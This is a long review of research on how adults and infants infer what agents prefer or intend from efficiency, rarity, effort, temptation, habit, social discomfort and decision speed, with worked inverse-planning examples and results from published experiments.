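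Full inverse planning fit adults' judgments less well when the agent had more kinds of shape left to collect, and so more ways to continue. The correlation between the number of kinds left and the model's fit was −0.71. The biased model showed no such decline. However, only three of the nine tasks left more than one kind of shape to collect, so the evidence for a steady decline is weak.

The researchers also designed every task so that the two models would favour different items. This helps tell the models apart, but it exaggerates how wrong full inverse planning would be in ordinary life, where the obvious plan is often the most efficient one. Full inverse planning fit a few participants better. Adjusting the strength of the bias for each person raised the average individual correlation to 0.738, compared with 0.513 for full inverse planning, though some of that gain comes from choosing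 the best of 11 settings.

People may still be using the efficiency principle. The biased model also assumes that agents prefer efficient plans, but it differs in how many alternatives the observer keeps in mind. The experiment asked about goals, not preferences, but the same limit on alternatives should affect inferences about preferences. If an onlooker at a crowded stall never notices an easy way to reach an apple, she won't infer anything about the woman's tastes from the woman's failure to take it.

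### Observers adjust to the person

A fixed rule about distance or rarity would fail with anyone who moves or chooses in an unusual way. Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger found that people quickly learn an agent's habitual movements and discount them when interpreting its actions. When people explained movements in their own words, they were guided by how efficient a path was for that agent rather than by its objective efficiency. So if the woman at the stall always zigzags, onlookers should stop treating her zigzags as a sign that she wants something along the way.

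*Children and adults can suspend core principles about objects and agents* also tested adjustments to the sampling principle. Participants saw an agent take four toys of the rarer kind from a box that held seven of that kind and 31 of another. Random picking would produce this result only about once in 2,100 tries. Then one toy of each kind appeared, both at the same distance from the agent, so neither required more walking. The agent went to the rarer kind in one condition, the common kind in another, and neither in a third. Participants later saw the agent take four rare toys from a new box, then said which of two equally distant toys it liked better.

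An observer using the noisy-choice model would not reverse her conclusion after one contrary move. Suppose, as with Squirrel, that an agent with a mild liking for the rarer toys is four times as likely to take any one of them as any one of the others. Seeing the agent take four rare toys from this box multiplies by 58 the odds that it has this mild liking rather than no preference. A step towards the common toy multiplies those odds by 0.4, which still leaves 23 to 1. An observer who nevertheless came to expect the agent to like the common toys would have changed her mind about why it takes things out of boxes. She might, for instance, think it is clearing away toys it doesn't want.

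The study concludes that a small amount of counterevidence on screen can lead children and adults to suspend core principles about objects and agents. If this includes the sampling principle, people don't treat rarity as a fixed sign of preference. The single-principle account fits this most easily, because it already requires a theory of why the agent acted. A dual-system account would need a way for experience with an agent to change how people interpret each cue.

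### From a good fit to a mental process

A model can match people's judgments closely without describing how they reach them. In the four versions of the fruit stall, the dual-system observer with the best weights has the wrong structure, and her figure for the rare, distant pear is more than a third too low. But her results still correlate at 0.93 with those of the single calculation on a logarithmic scale. In Baker and colleagues' maze, a rule about the latest moves also matched people's judgments almost as well as the best planning model did. A high correlation can't distinguish between different processes unless the experiment includes enough cases where they predict different judgments.

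Better rules for combining the two cues would make the processes even harder to distinguish. Suppose the dual-system observer learns to trust rarity less when the rare item is close by. With one extra adjustable number for that, she could come close to the single calculation in all four cases, but she could no longer predict those figures in advance. She would have to learn from examples how distance changes the weight given to rarity, whereas under the single principle this follows from rewards and costs. That is a good reason for scientists to prefer the simpler theory, but it does not show that the mind works that way, because a person who has watched others choose for decades has had plenty of examples to learn from.

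Averaging across participants adds to the difficulty. Suppose each participant imagines only one kind of shopper, either a pear-lover or an indifferent woman, and imagines the pear-lover with the probability that Bayes' rule assigns to her. For the rare, distant pear, 94 per cent of participants would then say "pear-lover", and the group average would match the full calculation even though nobody had carried it out. Psychologists have proposed that people approximate Bayesian inference in roughly this way, by sampling a few possibilities. The average rankings of shocks may also hide what individuals do.

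Judgments could follow one principle and still depend on two mechanisms. An onlooker might use one process to estimate how far the woman would have to walk and another to estimate how many apples there are, then combine both estimates in a single judgment of what she values. Damage or distraction could impair the counting but not the sense of distance. That would be evidence of separate processes, but both would still supply information to one theory of the agent.

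The dual-system account makes the stronger claim that each cue produces its own judgment of preference before the two are combined. An experimenter could test this by teaching people something about an agent using only one cue and seeing whether it changes how they use the other. For example, people might learn that a man doesn't mind walking by watching him walk long distances to fetch items identical to ones beside him. If they then saw him take the only pear on a table, with the pear by the entrance and nine apples at the far end, they should treat it as stronger evidence of a preference than they would for someone who hates walking, because he could easily have gone to the apples. If people judge rarity separately, only their judgment of distance should change. When the man doesn't mind walking at all, the factor for this pear rises from 2.1 to 6.9 under the single calculation, but only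 from 3.5 to 4.7 for the dual-system observer with the weights above.

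## Do infants and children start with one ability or several?

Adults could have a single principle because infants already have it, or because years of watching people have merged abilities that began separately. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues' 2018 comparison of models is consistent with both explanations, since they tested only adults. Testing infants is a better way to distinguish the two, because infants have had little time to merge separate abilities.

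"One ability" can mean two things. Infants might combine effort and reward in a single judgment, inferring from a hard climb how much the climber wants what is at the top. They might also reason about distance and rarity in the same way. An infant could combine effort and reward and still have a separate sense that five red discs are an odd selection from a box of mostly flowers. Most of the evidence from infants concerns effort and reward.

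### Jumping higher for one friend than for another

Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, tested whether infants can tell what a character likes from the effort it is willing to make. Infants watched a cartoon with a central character and two others, one yellow and one blue. One of these would jump and make a noise, the central character would set off towards it, and a barrier would fall in the way. The central character looked up at the top of the barrier, then either made a pleased "Mmmm!", backed up and jumped over, or made a neutral "Hmmm…" and returned to its starting place.

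For the yellow character, it jumped a low barrier but refused a medium one. For the blue character, it jumped the medium barrier but refused a high one. If it acts only when the reward exceeds the cost, its decisions put all the rewards and costs in order:

cost(low) < reward(yellow) < cost(medium) < reward(blue) < cost(high)

So it must like blue better, although it jumped and refused equally often for both.

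In the test, the central character stood on level ground, equally far from the other two, and went to one of them. Infants who had worked out the order should look longer if the character went to the yellow one. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with new infants, once using ramps of three slopes and once using gaps of three widths. Before the gap version, infants saw a ball roll off the edge of each gap and shatter.

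| Obstacle | Infants | Looking time when it chose the one it had worked less for | Looking time when it chose the one it had worked more for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers | 24 | 28.4 seconds | 21.8 seconds |
| Ramps | 24 | 30.9 seconds | 27.1 seconds |
| Gaps | 32 | 23.1 seconds | 17.5 seconds |

All three differences were statistically significant, though none by a wide margin. The p-value for the barriers was 0.019. For the ramps and gaps, the researchers had predicted the direction of the difference and used one-tailed tests; two-tailed tests would give p-values of about 0.03 and 0.04. The agreement between three groups of infants is more convincing than any one result. The researchers had also registered their methods and analysis for the gaps in advance.

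Together, the barriers, ramps and gaps rule out simpler cues than effort. A jump over a taller barrier is longer and faster, so infants could have relied on distance or speed, but on the ramps both were the same for every slope. The character still rose higher on the ramps for its favourite, which left height as a possible cue, so the researchers then used gaps, where every jump reached the same height. Jumps over barriers and gaps took equally long whatever their size, so infants could not have relied on duration there. Effort, unlike any single feature of the path, differed in all three experiments.

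Infants also look longer at things that are only visually new. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, pooled 76 published and unpublished studies with 1,899 infants and concluded that how an event looks and what it means each affect looking time. In Liu and colleagues' barrier experiment, infants looked longer at a flat approach to yellow than to blue, although visual novelty should have had the opposite effect. They had seen a bigger jump towards blue than towards yellow, so the flat approach to blue was the greater visual change.

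Infants could also have relied on the medium barrier alone. The character crossed it to reach blue but refused to cross it for yellow, so an infant could conclude that the character prefers blue without weighing effort against reward. Leaving out the refusals would rule out this explanation. If the character only jumped a low barrier for yellow and a high one for blue, infants would have no shared barrier to compare, but the higher jump would still suggest a greater reward.

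Liu and colleagues also compared several computer models with these results and with earlier findings on jumping and reaching (Liu, 2020, *Nature and origins of intuitive psychology in human infants*). One simplified version of the full model measured cost by path length, another measured reward by how often the agent chose a goal, and a third kept cost and reward separate instead of subtracting one from the other. Each simplified version failed to reproduce some of the findings, and only the full model reproduced them all.

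This is good evidence that infants combine cost and reward by ten months. It provides little evidence about rarity, because the cartoon had one yellow character and one blue, and none of the findings depended on how many goals of each kind there were.

### A banana on a tall box

Older children can answer a direct question about what someone likes. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2014), in *I'd do anything for a cookie (but I won't do that)*, showed five- and six-year-olds a puppet named Ernie, a short box and a box about twice as tall. The experimenter explained that the short box was easy for Ernie to climb and that the tall one made him tired, correcting five children who had first picked the short box as the harder one. When a banana and a slice of watermelon were both on the short box, Ernie took the banana. When the banana was on the tall box and the watermelon on the short one,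 he took the watermelon. The experimenter then asked which treat Ernie liked most.

In their 2016 review, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe this as a choice between crackers and cookies at different distances. The original used fruit at different heights, but the logic is the same.

A child who counts Ernie's choices gets a tie, because he took each treat once. But the two choices don't carry the same information:

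- With both treats on the short box, reward(banana) > reward(watermelon).
- With the banana on the tall box, reward(banana) − reward(watermelon) < cost(tall box) − cost(short box).

Taking the watermelon therefore shows only that Ernie's preference for bananas is too weak to justify the extra climb, so taking the banana is still evidence of that preference.

The same holds if Ernie's choices are noisy. Suppose he values one treat 1 unit more than the other, climbing the tall box takes 2 units more effort, and κ is 1. Taking the banana when both treats are on the short box multiplies the odds that he prefers bananas by 2.7. Taking the watermelon when the banana is on the tall box multiplies them by only 0.77, because he would probably do that even if he preferred bananas. Together, the two choices make the odds 2.1 to 1 in favour of bananas. The experimenter said that Ernie "always" chose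 this way, and if children imagined three rounds of both choices, the odds would be 9 to 1.

Twelve of the 16 children said Ernie liked the banana best, or the fruit that took its place, since the researchers swapped the fruits for some children. Another 16 children saw the treats on the table beside the boxes, so Ernie never had to climb. Only seven of them picked the treat he had taken when both lay beside the short box. This control shows that children didn't simply pick the treat that had moved.

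The samples are small, however. Twelve out of 16 is significant at the usual level in a one-tailed test (p = 0.04) but not in a two-tailed one (p = 0.08). The difference between the two groups has a two-tailed p-value of about 0.15 by Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. Children may also have used a rule of thumb, such as trusting only the choice in which both treats were equally easy to get. To use that rule, they would still have to understand that a difference in effort makes a choice unfair, but they wouldn't have to work out how much weight to give the climb.

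The follow-up experiments are harder to explain by that rule. In one, the experimenter said that Cookie Monster liked cookies better than crackers, that Grover liked both equally, and that only one of them could climb the tall box. Both puppets took a cookie when the treats were on the short box, and both took a cracker when the cookie was on the tall box. When asked who couldn't climb, 12 of 16 children named Cookie Monster. In a parallel version with clovers and daisies, where Grover had the strong preference, 13 of 16 named Grover. Children couldn't answer by counting choices, because the two puppets behaved identically. They had to reason that a puppet who preferred cookies would have climbed up for one if he could.

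In another experiment, children placed the treats themselves to find out whether a puppet could climb, and 14 of 16 put his favourite on the tall box. The algebra shows why this is the better test. Let H and L be the rewards of his favourite and the other treat. If his favourite is on the short box, he will take it however well he climbs, because

H − cost(short box) > L − cost(tall box)

is true for any climber. If it is on the tall box, he will go up only when the extra climb costs less than H − L, so his choice reveals how hard he finds climbing. Children might just have thought that treats belong in high places, where parents often put them. The researchers therefore ran a version with two puppets who had opposite tastes, and the child had to choose which one to send in. Twelve of 16 chose the puppet whose favourite was on the tall box.

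*Children's understanding of the costs and rewards underlying rational action* (Gweon, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2015) is the journal publication of these four experiments, with the same total of 96 children, so it doesn't count as a replication. In every experiment, the experimenter told or showed the children either the costs or the rewards. The researchers say they don't know whether children can infer both at once, as an onlooker must when watching a stranger.

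### Two cues to a goal at nine months

The psychologists Mikolaj Hernik and Victoria Southgate described infants' abilities in terms of several cues rather than one principle. They began by asking why infants expect a woman to keep reaching for a teddy bear if she has chosen it over a ball, but not if the bear was the only toy there at first. Other researchers had proposed that infants recognise the lone toy as her goal, but can't predict what she will do when a second toy is added because they don't know which one she prefers.

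*Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers* offers a different explanation, that infants may never have seen the toy as the person's goal. Reaching for a lone toy doesn't show her choosing it over anything else, and a straight reach with nothing in the way gives little sign of efficiency. If this explanation is right, a clear sign of efficiency should lead infants to see the toy as her goal, even though they would still know nothing about her preferences.

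Hernik and Southgate tested this with three groups of 16 nine-month-olds. One group saw a red block enter an animated scene and travel around a wall to a lone object. Then the object moved to the other side, a new object took its place, and the block went to one of them. A second group saw the block make the same detour with no wall there. A third saw it make the detour around a wall so short that a much smaller detour would have been enough.

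| What infants saw first | Looking time when the block went to the new object | Looking time when it went to the old object | Infants who looked longer at the choice of the new object |
|---|---|---|---|
| A necessary detour | 10.8 seconds | 7.4 seconds | 12 of 16 |
| A detour with no wall | 5.1 seconds | 6.0 seconds | 7 of 16 |
| A detour around a short wall | 7.6 seconds | 9.7 seconds | 8 of 16 |

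Only infants who saw the block make a necessary detour expected it to keep going to the old object. Their looking pattern differed from that of each of the other groups, but the differences were only just significant (p = 0.038 and p = 0.048). Without the short-wall group, the result could have meant that infants treated any wall as a second thing the block could have gone to, and read the block's path as a choice of the object over the wall.

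So infants can identify a goal from either efficiency or selection alone. A single principle predicts much the same result, even though this looks like evidence for separate abilities. Suppose an infant thinks that any object's reward to the block is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 4, and that the effort of the detour offsets 2 units of reward. After seeing the block make the detour, the infant knows that the old object is worth at least 2 to it, but has learned nothing about the new one. The probability that the block prefers the old object is then 0.75. A needless detour doesn't support this inference, because a block that wanted the object would have gone straight to it.

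A straight approach that costs 1 would still put the probability at 0.63. The naive utility calculus therefore predicts a weak expectation where earlier experiments found none, although looking times may be too variable to reveal an effect of that size. The calculus also predicts that infants will be surer about the old object after a longer necessary detour, with a probability of 0.88 if the detour costs 3. If efficiency is just a sign that something is a goal, any efficient detour should make infants equally sure. The data can't distinguish these predictions, because each infant in the first group saw walls of three widths.

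The experiment also concerns goals rather than preferences. Hernik and Southgate's central claim is that infants can predict an action without knowing what the agent prefers. They leave open how the two cues interact, including whether infants would attribute a goal to an agent who selects an object but takes an inefficient route to it.

At least at 12 months, infants seem to form the same idea of a goal from both kinds of evidence. In *Evidence for a unitary goal concept in 12-month-old infants* (2011), Biro, Verschoor and Coenen report that infants who had inferred an agent's goal from how it used a means to an end could use that goal to predict which outcome the agent would choose in another situation. That would be hard to explain if infants had one notion of goals for efficient movement and another for choices. But it doesn't show that they infer goals from the two kinds of evidence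 in the same way.

### What three-month-olds understand about reaching

If the abilities were separate, one might appear before the other. Three-month-olds are useful here because they can't yet reach for and grasp objects. In one procedure, researchers give them Velcro-covered mittens that let them pick up soft toys by batting at them. Liu and Almeida (2022), in *Knowing before doing*, describe how infants expect other people to reach efficiently and for particular objects after a few minutes with the mittens. Under some conditions, though, infants show these expectations with no training, which seems to conflict with the first finding.

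Liu describes five experiments of the second kind, with 152 infants. In the clearest one, a person reached over a barrier and touched an object, which lit up. Once the barrier was gone, untrained three-month-olds looked longer if she made the same arching reach than if she reached directly. They did not look longer at the arching reach if her hand had stopped short of the object and it had lit up half a second later. The researchers repeated this comparison with new infants under a preregistered plan and got the same result.

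In *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, Woo, Liu and Spelke (2023) showed 20 three-month-olds a person repeatedly touching one of two objects, a bear or a ball, and making both change colour. After the objects swapped places, the infants looked for 22.0 seconds whether she touched the other object or the same one in its new place. Under similar conditions, infants of this age expect efficient reaches but don't expect a person to keep choosing the same object.

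Woo and colleagues explain this with a single ability, though it might also suggest an early ability to judge efficiency and a later one to interpret choices. A person who always reaches for the bear on the left could want the bear, or she could want to touch that spot. Her reaches are equally probable either way, so by Bayes' rule they should not change an infant's beliefs about which she wants. Older infants expect people to reach for objects rather than places, perhaps because they reach for objects themselves, but three-month-olds may not favour either explanation.

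If this is right, infants should do better when given better evidence, and they did. Those who saw a person reach for the same object in different places learned that she wanted the object, while those who saw her reach for the same place, whatever object was there, learned that she wanted the place. They drew no such conclusions when her movements were passive. Across the five experiments, with 117 infants, their failures seem to reflect what they assumed about reaching rather than an inability to learn from choices.

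Shari Liu co-wrote the study of ten-month-olds, both sets of experiments with three-month-olds and both pooled analyses. The findings support one another, but they aren't independent, so replications by laboratories with no stake in the theory would add more than another experiment by the same group.

### An experiment with distance and rarity

None of these studies varied distance and rarity together. The children who watched Squirrel saw a box with every toy within his reach, and those who watched Ernie saw only one treat of each kind. Toddlers of 18 to 24 months infer preferences from rarity and ten-month-olds infer them from effort, but the age difference is weak evidence of which ability comes first, because the experiments used different methods.

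Ernie's boxes would make a suitable test. An experimenter could put one banana on the short box and nine slices of watermelon on the tall box, and have Ernie take the banana. The experimenter would tell some children that Ernie climbs the tall box easily, others that climbing it tires him a little, and the rest that it wears him out. The experimenter would then put one banana and one slice of watermelon on the short box and ask the children which Ernie likes better.

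The layout matches the one with the rare pear by the entrance, so the accounts' predictions differ in the same way. As the climb gets harder, a child who uses a single principle should become almost equally likely to give either answer, while a child who judges rarity separately should keep saying that Ernie likes bananas.

The experimenter would need to test several ages and check that children at each age can use rarity when all the treats are equally easy to reach, and effort when there is one treat of each kind. If three-year-olds pass both checks and discount the banana when the climb is hard, a shared principle is in place early. If they pass both checks but keep choosing the banana, while seven-year-olds discount it, separate abilities have probably merged. Without the checks, the same change with age could just mean that younger children lost track of the boxes. A version for ten-month-olds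 could use barriers and looking times, with one blue object in the open and nine yellow ones behind a wall.

The test would need many more children than the earlier ones. If 75 per cent of children choose the banana when Ernie climbs easily and 55 per cent do when the tall box wears him out, an experimenter would need about 88 children per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The experiment in which children watched Ernie choose between a banana and a slice of watermelon had 16 per group.

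## Do ignorance, bias and relationships break the efficiency principle?

The agents in the studies so far mostly behaved sensibly, taking detours around walls and giving up on treats that were too hard to reach. Real people also walk past the shop they were looking for, or eat things they had resolved not to eat. If observers assumed only that everyone gets what they want with the least effort, this behaviour should baffle them, but they still draw conclusions about what the person likes.

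### A walk that suits neither restaurant

Observers can misjudge what people prefer if they ignore people's mistakes. When someone smokes every day while wishing to quit, an observer who treats each cigarette as a considered choice, apart from some random noise, will conclude that the smoker values smoking. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) extended inverse planning to agents who are wrong about the world or give in to temptation.

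The main example is Alice, who is looking for lunch. She sets out on the shortest path to a vegetarian café but eats at a doughnut shop on the way. Her walk is inefficient whichever she wanted. If she wanted the café, she should have kept going, and if she wanted a doughnut, another branch of the same shop was closer to where she started.

Evans and colleagues explain the walk with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value. If k is 1 and each step is a day, $100 today is worth more than $110 tomorrow (100 against 55), but $110 in 31 days is worth more than $100 in 30 (3.44 against 3.23). A person who now prefers to wait for the $110 will therefore switch to the $100 when day 30 comes.

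The model gives each restaurant one value on arrival and another a step later, so someone can enjoy a doughnut and then regret it. Suppose each doughnut shop is worth 10 on arrival and −8 a step later, and the café is worth 4 and then 5. The nearer doughnut shop is three steps from the start, the other is four, and the café is six.

| Where Alice stands | Nearer doughnut shop | Doughnut shop on her route | Café |
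|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.90 | 0.67 | 1.20 |
| One step from the shop on her route | further behind her | 2.33 | 2.00 |

The café is her best option at the start, but not once she smells the doughnuts. Without discounting, the café is worth 9 to her and a doughnut 2, so an observer who judges only by where she ate would wrongly conclude that she prefers doughnuts.

Alice is what Evans and colleagues call a naive agent, because she plans as if she will keep her present priorities. Beth, a sophisticated agent with the same tastes, foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid it. If that route is eight steps, the café is worth 0.94 to her at the start, which is more than the nearer doughnut shop or the short route, on which she knows she would end up with a doughnut. Her detour looks wasteful on a map, but it makes sense because she expects to give in to temptation on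 the short route.

The model uses Bayes' rule to infer the agent's tastes, beliefs, discounting and noise together from her actions. Several combinations can explain the same walk. Alice may be naive, her choices may be very noisy, or she may not know about the nearer doughnut shop. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* proves that behaviour alone cannot uniquely separate a person's rewards from her way of planning, so the observer needs prior assumptions to choose between these explanations.

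### What people made of Alice and Beth

Evans and colleagues compared the model with people's judgments in three experiments. In the first, 120 participants had seen the agent go efficiently to the café twice and knew that its knowledge of the restaurants was accurate. They then rated four explanations for either Alice's walk or Beth's. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's walk and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's.

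In the second experiment, participants knew nothing about the agent's tastes or knowledge and wrote their own explanations, 31 of them for Alice's walk and 40 for Beth's. For Beth's walk, the researchers also closed a noodle shop along the route. Participants now explained the walks by ignorance or simple preference more often than by temptation. They suggested that the agent hadn't known about the closer doughnut shop, liked the second one better, or had set out for noodles and found the shop closed. The model's three best types of explanation for each walk matched the participants'.

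The model rates temptation lower here because it explains the observed walk only if the café's later value falls within a limited range. In the worked example, with everything else fixed, that range is 2.6 to 6.7. Below it, Alice goes straight to the nearer doughnut shop, and above it, she walks past the farther one. But if she doesn't know about the nearer shop, almost any café that she likes less than doughnuts produces the same walk.

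The third experiment tested whether people allow for temptation or simply count choices. Fifty people saw an agent choose doughnuts twice and the café once, with Beth's detour as the café trip. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, whereas a model without temptation made doughnuts more likely. Of the participants, 54 per cent (±7 points) said the café, which is too close to an even split to establish a majority. The result suggests that people weren't just counting, since nearly everyone would then have said doughnuts, but guessing would also produce an even split. The explanations in the first two experiments are better evidence that people allow for temptation.

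*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) takes a similar approach to biases in what people attend to.

### Habits that observers underrate

Habit is another reason people miss the efficient option. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) asked 264 adults to predict an agent's route home from work. The agent took the shortest route either twice or eight times before a shortcut opened. After two trips, 94 per cent of participants expected the agent to take the shortcut, compared with 86 per cent after eight.

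Participants therefore made some allowance for habit, but probably too little. Gershman and colleagues cite a virtual-maze study in which most people, after nine trips, overlooked half of the shortcuts that later became available. In a follow-up, 51 people read that the commuter might form a habit and estimated how likely he was to miss the shortcut. Their average estimate was below 50 per cent even when he had made 20 trips.

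When the agent ignored the shortcut, 57 per cent of people who had seen eight trips mentioned habit or routine in their explanations, compared with 43 per cent of those who had seen two. So people seem to assume efficiency first and turn to habit mainly when efficiency doesn't explain the agent's choice. If a regular customer at the fruit stall walks to the far end for pears each morning mostly out of habit, an onlooker who reasons this way will overestimate how much she likes them.

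### Two people and one burrito

Some actions look inefficient because an observer has overlooked something the people involved want to avoid. For example, two coworkers at a food truck who can afford only one burrito might walk to another truck to borrow a knife, although they could take turns biting. Most people would understand that the coworkers don't want to bite the same burrito, and would expect a couple to share it without getting a knife.

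Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, added this kind of cost to inverse planning. They treat the pair as a single agent and split the cost of an action into physical effort and discomfort:

cost = effort + risk × (1 − intimacy)^γ

Risk is how much the action exposes two people to each other, for instance through saliva, physical closeness or secrets. Intimacy runs from 0 for the most formal relationship to 1 for the most intimate, where the discomfort disappears. The exponent γ sets how quickly discomfort falls as intimacy increases.

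To see what this does to an inference, suppose a burrito is worth either 1 or 4 to the pair, fetching a knife costs 2, and biting from the same burrito costs coworkers 3 in discomfort and a couple nothing. Walking away has a utility of 0, and κ is 1. The softmax rule then gives an observer these factors:

| What the pair does | What it is evidence for | Odds multiply by, for coworkers | Odds multiply by, for a couple |
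|---|---|---|---|
| Bites from the same burrito | They want it a lot | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Walks away | They want it only a little | 7.4 | 15 |

Coworkers who share bites of a burrito must be hungry, since they put up with the awkwardness. A couple who walk away from the burrito can't have wanted it much, because nothing else was stopping them.

The observer can use the same calculation to infer the relationship. Seeing the pair share bites multiplies the odds that they are a couple by 7.4 if they want the burrito only a little, but by 3.5 if they want it a lot, because hunger then helps to explain the sharing. It drops to 1.7 if the effort of fetching a knife is 4 instead of 2.

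Chen and colleagues tested these predictions in six experiments with 1,554 adults in the United States. Participants read 16 short stories and rated their beliefs before and after learning what the pair did. Four experiments were about food. The other two were about acts such as sharing a towel, sleeping under one blanket or confiding in someone about a breakup.

People's judgments changed in the directions the model predicts. They took sharing as stronger evidence of desire in formal relationships, and declining to share as stronger evidence of a lack of desire in intimate ones. They took sharing bites as weaker evidence of intimacy when the pair were hungry or a knife was hard to get. Across conditions, the model's predictions correlated with people's average judgments at about 0.99 in both the food and non-food experiments.

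### How much does discomfort add?

A correlation that high between averages says little about whether the model needs every part. Chen and colleagues therefore compared it with a standard model that has no discomfort and with a model that has only discomfort. They scored each model on how probable it made individual answers to stories they had left out of the fitting. On this scale, an advantage of 0.69 means that a model makes a participant's answers twice as probable. These are the full model's advantages under the analysis that the researchers planned in advance:

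| Experiment | Participants | What they judged | Advantage over model without discomfort | Advantage over model with only discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, food | 481 | Desire | 0.11 | 3.30 |
| 1b, food | 237 | Desire and effort | −0.03 | 5.30 |
| 2a, food | 239 | Relationship | 4.33 | 0.08 |
| 2b, food | 120 | Relationship and effort | 2.55 | 3.06 |
| 3a, other | 239 | Desire and effort | −0.03 | 4.06 |
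| 3b, other | 238 | Relationship and effort | 2.12 | 1.92 |

All the large advantages are over rival models that cannot produce an answer to at least one of the questions. A model without discomfort cannot infer a relationship, and a model with only discomfort cannot infer desire or effort. Over rivals that could answer every question, the advantage was at most 0.11. In experiments 1b and 3a, including discomfort in the model did not measurably improve its predictions of individual answers.

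After looking at the model's errors, Chen and colleagues gave more weight to alternatives that bear on the question, such as fetching a knife when participants had to judge how far away the knives were. With this change, the advantage over the model without discomfort rose to 0.34 in experiment 1b and 0.15 in 3a. They disclose that they made the change after seeing the data and had originally planned to use the correlation only as a secondary measure.

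They argue that the main theoretical question is whether judgments differ between conditions, which a score for individual answers can obscure. This is reasonable. People's average judgments of desire clearly depended on the relationship, while the standard model's predictions barely did. The experiments therefore support the idea that people consider discomfort a cost, though discomfort explains only a small part of the variation between people's answers.

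These findings provide less support for a single calculation. People could instead infer the relationship from discomfort alone and everything else from the standard model, but Chen and colleagues did not test this two-part account. The best evidence against it is that hunger and distant knives weakened people's inferences about intimacy, which we would not expect if they judged intimacy from discomfort alone.

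### Reading a preference from hesitation

Hesitation also looks inefficient, because it takes time and gains nothing that an observer can see. Yet it can be informative. *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences* (Gates, Callaway and colleagues, 2021) opens with two replies to an invitation to go on a date, an instant "Yes!" and a slow "…yes". Both accept, but only the first suggests enthusiasm. A single choice shows only which option a person prefers, but its speed can also show how strongly they prefer it, because people hesitate most between options they like about equally.

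Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues (2024), in *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone*, tested whether observers can infer what someone prefers from decision speed when they can't see the choice. They recorded 16 people, the "dictators", choosing between ways of splitting points between themselves and someone else. Then 46 observers watched 12 decisions by each dictator and estimated which split that person would like best. Depending on the dictator, the observers saw the choices, how long each took, both or neither.

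| What observers saw | Correlation between their final estimate and the dictator's preference |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.13 (not significant) |
| Speed only | 0.41 |
| Choices only | 0.84 |
| Both | 0.84 |

Observers learned something from speed alone, but much less than from choices, and speed added nothing once they could see the choices. One reason is that a fast decision is ambiguous. Suppose a dictator would ideally keep 60 per cent of the points. A choice between keeping 50 and 70 per cent is hard because both are equally far from the ideal, so the observer can infer from a slow decision that the ideal is around 60. A choice between 60 and 90 per cent is easy. The observer can tell from a fast decision that the ideal isn't near the midpoint of 75, but not whether it is higher or lower.

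Bavard and colleagues found that a cruder procedure described people better than an ideal observer that combines many such clues. After a slow decision, an observer using this procedure moves the current estimate towards the midpoint of the two options. After a fast one, the observer assumes that the dictator took whichever option the current estimate favours, so an early mistake can reinforce itself. When people saw only the speed of decisions, the procedure's predictions of their accuracy had a correlation of 0.47 with their actual accuracy, compared with 0.10 for the ideal observer. The difference is significant in a one-tailed test (p = 0.029) but not quite in a two-tailed one (p = 0.06).

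Decision speed is neither a spatial nor a statistical cue, because the dictators did not move through space and neither option was rarer than the other. The single-principle account can include speed if observers also have a theory of how long decisions take, but people who saw only speed did not use such a theory the way an ideal reasoner would.

### Following someone on a pointless detour

A needless detour can be revealing when someone else copies it. Bas and Mascaro (2023), in *Infants are sensitive to the social signaling value of shared inefficient behaviors*, showed 15-month-olds a cartoon with two leaders and a third character. One leader took a winding path to a star because maze walls left no other way. The other took an equally winding path through an empty enclosure. Sixteen infants saw the third character follow each leader along its path, and another 16 saw it only watch.

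In the test, all three characters were in open space, and the third character approached one of the leaders.

| What the third character had done | Looking time when it approached the efficient leader | Looking time when it approached the inefficient leader |
|---|---|---|
| Watched both leaders | 10.1 seconds | 17.5 seconds |
| Followed both leaders | 21.4 seconds | 14.0 seconds |

Infants who saw the character watch expected it to prefer the efficient leader, while those who saw it follow expected the opposite. Both differences were significant (p = 0.020 and p = 0.004), as was the reversal between the groups (p < 0.001).

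The result is evidence against a simple dual system in which infants judge efficiency and following separately and add the results. Under that system, the efficient leader should have come out ahead, since both leaders were followed equally. Instead, it seems to have mattered whether anything else could explain the following. In the maze, a follower who cared nothing for the leader would have taken the same path, so following was no evidence of a bond. In the empty enclosure, such a follower would have gone straight to the star. If an indifferent follower took the winding path by chance only one time in 20, and a devoted follower always took it, seeing the detour copied would multiply the odds of devotion by 20.

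Bas and Mascaro don't claim that infants judged efficiency itself. A leader that winds around for no reason is also hard to predict, and infants may have reacted to the unpredictability. The groups were small, and the experiment tested only one kind of action.

### Can any action count as efficient?

These studies explain odd behaviour with temptation, discomfort or loyalty to a leader. A sceptic could object that any action can be explained this way, because a utility function that gives that action a value of 1 and every other action 0 makes it the agent's best choice. If the woman at the fruit stall circles it twice before taking the pear, one could say that she enjoys circling. If such explanations are always allowed, the efficiency principle can't predict what anyone will do.

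Observers do sometimes invent rewards like this. Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about ‘irrational’ actions*, found that when a movement is clearly intentional but achieves nothing in the outside world, as in dancing, adults conclude that the movement itself is the goal. *The role of context in “overimitation”* proposes that children copy pointless steps in a demonstration for the same reason.

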